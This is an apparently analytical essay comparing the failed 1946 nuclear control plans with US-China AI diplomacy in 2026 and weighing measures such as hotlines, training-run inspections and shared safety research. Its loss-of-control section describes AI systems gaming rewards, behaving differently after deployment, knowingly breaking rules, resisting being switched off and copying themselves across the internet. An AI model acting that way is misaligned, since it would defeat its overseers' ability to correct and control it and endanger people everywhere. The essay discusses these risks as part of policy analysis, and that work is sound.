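In March 1946 a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. The group believed that inspectors alone could not stop countries from turning civilian nuclear work into weapons. It therefore proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would gain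 a large advantage. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the talks, presented a harsher version in June. No country would have a veto over atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. This would have required the Soviet Union to give up valuable secrets at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until late in the process and could withdraw without losing much.

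The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that would instead have required the United States to disarm first and trust Soviet promises. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, punish violations under their own laws and keep the veto. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

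Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several things were each enough to make it fail, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Still, radical ideas had become official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, partly because Secretary of State James Byrnes, at first a hawk, had found that the bomb did not help him negotiate with Moscow.

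Later, more modest agreements achieved more. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and abolished a class of shorter-range ones in 1987, with inspectors on each other's territory. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But these agreements came only after huge build-ups and dangerous crises, and they can lapse, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons did in February 2026.

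This history supports modest AI agreements that each side can check, carried out in an order that doesn't require either side to expose itself first. Other parts of it apply poorly to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop AI, that it already has great economic value, and that its dangers are harder to picture than a ruined city. Extra warheads also stop being useful once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas nobody knows of a similar point for AI. But today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946.

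### Loss of control as the common threat

Loss of control over AI is the main candidate for a danger that the United States and China could face together. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that seems to match what they want, but Rendall and colleagues explain that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about why a system behaves well, so it may act differently once people are using it. Rendall and colleagues' evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules includes investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

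A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them, for example by using resources they need. It would also have reason to prevent people from switching it off, since being switched off would defeat almost any goal, and it could spread copies of itself through the internet. A system that escaped from an American laboratory could therefore endanger China as much as the United States.

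Katzke and Futerman warn that a system able to defeat a great power would also be disastrous if it escaped. They add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, since rivals would otherwise keep up. In theory, the risk of losing control is also highest when abilities grow that fast.

The likelihood of losing control of AI is disputed. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher, though such AI would not necessarily be superintelligent or succeed in gaining power. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

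#### How racing could make it worse

A race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and talent away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares officials' likely attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction may accept a large risk of extinction to avoid it.

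Having several independent projects also creates more chances for a mistake, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. If two projects each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is 19%. With ten projects it is 65%. A 2020 count found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few of them could afford the chips that leading models need. An agreement between two governments would therefore have to cover any other project able to catch up.

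Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, made a broader case in *Against racing to AGI*, which rests on three claims:

- Supporters of racing underestimate the risks, which include nuclear instability as well as weaker safety research.
- They overestimate the prize, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser.
- They neglect alternatives, such as international cooperation and carefully designed deterrence, that could deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk.

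The first two claims may be compatible, because superintelligence could threaten humanity even if it were too weak to dominate China. China's nuclear weapons restrain the United States because Americans have cities to lose, but an AI system outside anyone's control might have nothing comparable to lose. The third claim is the least certain, because it depends on governments accepting agreements that they have so far avoided.

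Aschenbrenner expects a comfortable lead to reduce this risk, but Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the US government would want to use that lead to improve safety. They find that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI but shown little concern about controlling superintelligence.

### Alarm and action in 2026

During Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

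Trump then told reporters why he did not want to go further: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, and he compared warnings about it to "hoaxes" such as climate change. In Sears's terms, this is only partly national securitisation, because Trump was protecting a lead over a rival but also denied that there was a common danger to weigh against it. That is closer to the early disagreement about the bomb that Rendall describes.

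Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI there. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. It also reports that Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. Trump seemed warmer than in September, but his government still promoted AI as a national contest. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) advertised his Fox News interview from Shenzhen, in which he talked about super intelligence, as "a message of American resurgence". The White House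 website lists "Lead the World in SI" among its top priorities.

It is not clear exactly what the leaders agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on basic safety measures, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced one on military AI. Xiong's report mentions neither. According to AsiaOne, Bessent first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that they should do so before any "major military operation". The second version would allow autonomous drones in small attacks. He added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

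China sounds more alarmed in public. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

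An essay in a party journal makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to discuss, but it is not state policy. A law would bind Chinese companies, but not the armed forces of either country. Beijing may use "human control" to mean the party's control over what AI tells people as well as protection from runaway machines.

The two governments have announced no limits on how powerful an AI system either may build and no inspections of each other's data centres. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026), analysts said that the new controls and an unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

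### Which measures would help

Different measures address different parts of the argument against racing, so a government that fears accidental war needs different tools from one that fears an attack on its laboratories.

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on large training runs | A race that starts because each side suspects the other | Finding hidden chips and data centres |
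| Agreed red lines | A bid for a decisive lead | A limit both sides can recognise in time |
| Crisis hotlines | War by mistake | Somebody answering |
| Shared safety research | Loss of control by either side | Methods that do not also strengthen the rival |
| Benefit sharing | An attack by a state that fears losing everything | A promise the winner cannot break |
| Unilateral restraint | A hostile response to American or Chinese policy | The rival noticing and believing it |

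Hotlines are the easiest of these to set up and the closest to existing, though they do nothing to slow a race. A call to Beijing might have cleared up the false report about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it. But after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Checks on training runs are the most ambitious measure. Governments could declare their large data centres, and inspectors could compare the number of chips with sales records and monitor each site's electricity use. Inspectors might also examine the chips' records to confirm that no single run had exceeded an agreed size. The checks would have to do this without exposing a model's weights or a company's methods. In a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it knew the other was doing so, such evidence could be enough to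 prevent a race.

States can share safety research without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to AI, because no state gains when its rival loses control of it.

A hypothetical case shows when that reasoning holds. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and China has a 40% chance, and that either would have a 20% chance of losing control. American researchers then find a method that halves this risk. If they keep it secret, the overall risk of losing control is 14%, and if they share it, the risk is 10%. Sharing also raises the chance that China builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, from 32% to 36%. The United States therefore gains from sharing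 as long as it considers loss of control worse than Chinese success. If the method also made Chinese AI more capable and raised China's chance of coming first to 50%, sharing would be worthwhile only if loss of control were more than about three times as bad as Chinese success. Many safety methods do make AI more useful, so sharing them could help a rival catch up.

Benefit sharing reduces how much a country loses by coming second. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, when the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20, a country can gain 16 by accelerating alone, which outweighs a shared cost of 10. If the winner had to pass on 20, leaving 80 and 40, the gain would fall to 8, and going steadily would make sense as long as the other country did the same. The commitment problem again weakens this approach.

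Mazarr proposes an alternative to threats of sabotage that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It combines promises not to attack with better intelligence, continued investment and resilience. The two countries would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would use its new capabilities with restraint, so that others did not expect it to subjugate them. It would also use its intelligence to trace attacks and spot AI systems escaping control.

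Most of this would help the United States even if China did nothing in return. But China might find it hard to tell investment meant to keep pace from investment meant to win. The strategy also relies on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually. The strategy would do more to prevent war than to prevent loss of control, since neither country would have to slow down.

### Cheating, hidden projects and emergency powers

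A country could sign an agreement and then build superintelligence in secret. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons, so the fear is realistic. But inspectors only need to catch a dangerous violation before it succeeds. If they have a 10% chance of finding a secret project each month, a two-year project has about an 8% chance of staying hidden, while a six-month project has about a 53% chance.

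Better algorithms will make dangerous training runs easier to hide. If a run needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year, it will need about 3,000 in five years and fewer than 100 in ten. Rendall and colleagues accept that restrictions on hardware will probably fail in the long run. They think it may be more feasible to steer AI towards uses that favour defenders and to work together on safety than to cap what AI can do. Limits on large runs could still gain several years. They might also slow the improvement in algorithms, because researchers need many chips to test new ideas.

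Trump objects that restraint would give up the American lead. This is a good argument against stopping alone for long, since the lead is only a few months. It is much weaker against a pause that both countries can verify, because a country six months ahead at the start would still be roughly six months ahead at the end. Both countries would have to begin at the same time or in small matching steps. The 1946 plans did not meet this condition because each side wanted the other to take the first serious risk.

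The last objection concerns who would hold power under such an agreement. A government that claims to protect humanity can demand more than one that claims to protect its own borders, and its critics will find it harder to refuse. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether Sears's proposal to put humanity's survival at the centre of security policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Baruch's plan, which used a common danger to justify threatening a rival with atomic attack, shows why they might worry. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that visions of catastrophe have increasingly led to efforts to manage risks and stop weapons from spreading, and less to disarmament or bans. Such policies can leave the most dangerous technology with the states that already have it.

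Supporters of an agreement could reduce this danger by limiting it to the largest training runs, publishing its rules and giving it an end date that governments must vote to extend. They could also follow the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and divide the dangerous facilities among countries so that nobody can seize them all. Each of these limits has drawbacks. For example, an agreement that covers only the largest runs will miss more hidden projects as algorithms improve, and closing that gap would mean inspecting many more computers and giving the inspectors more power.
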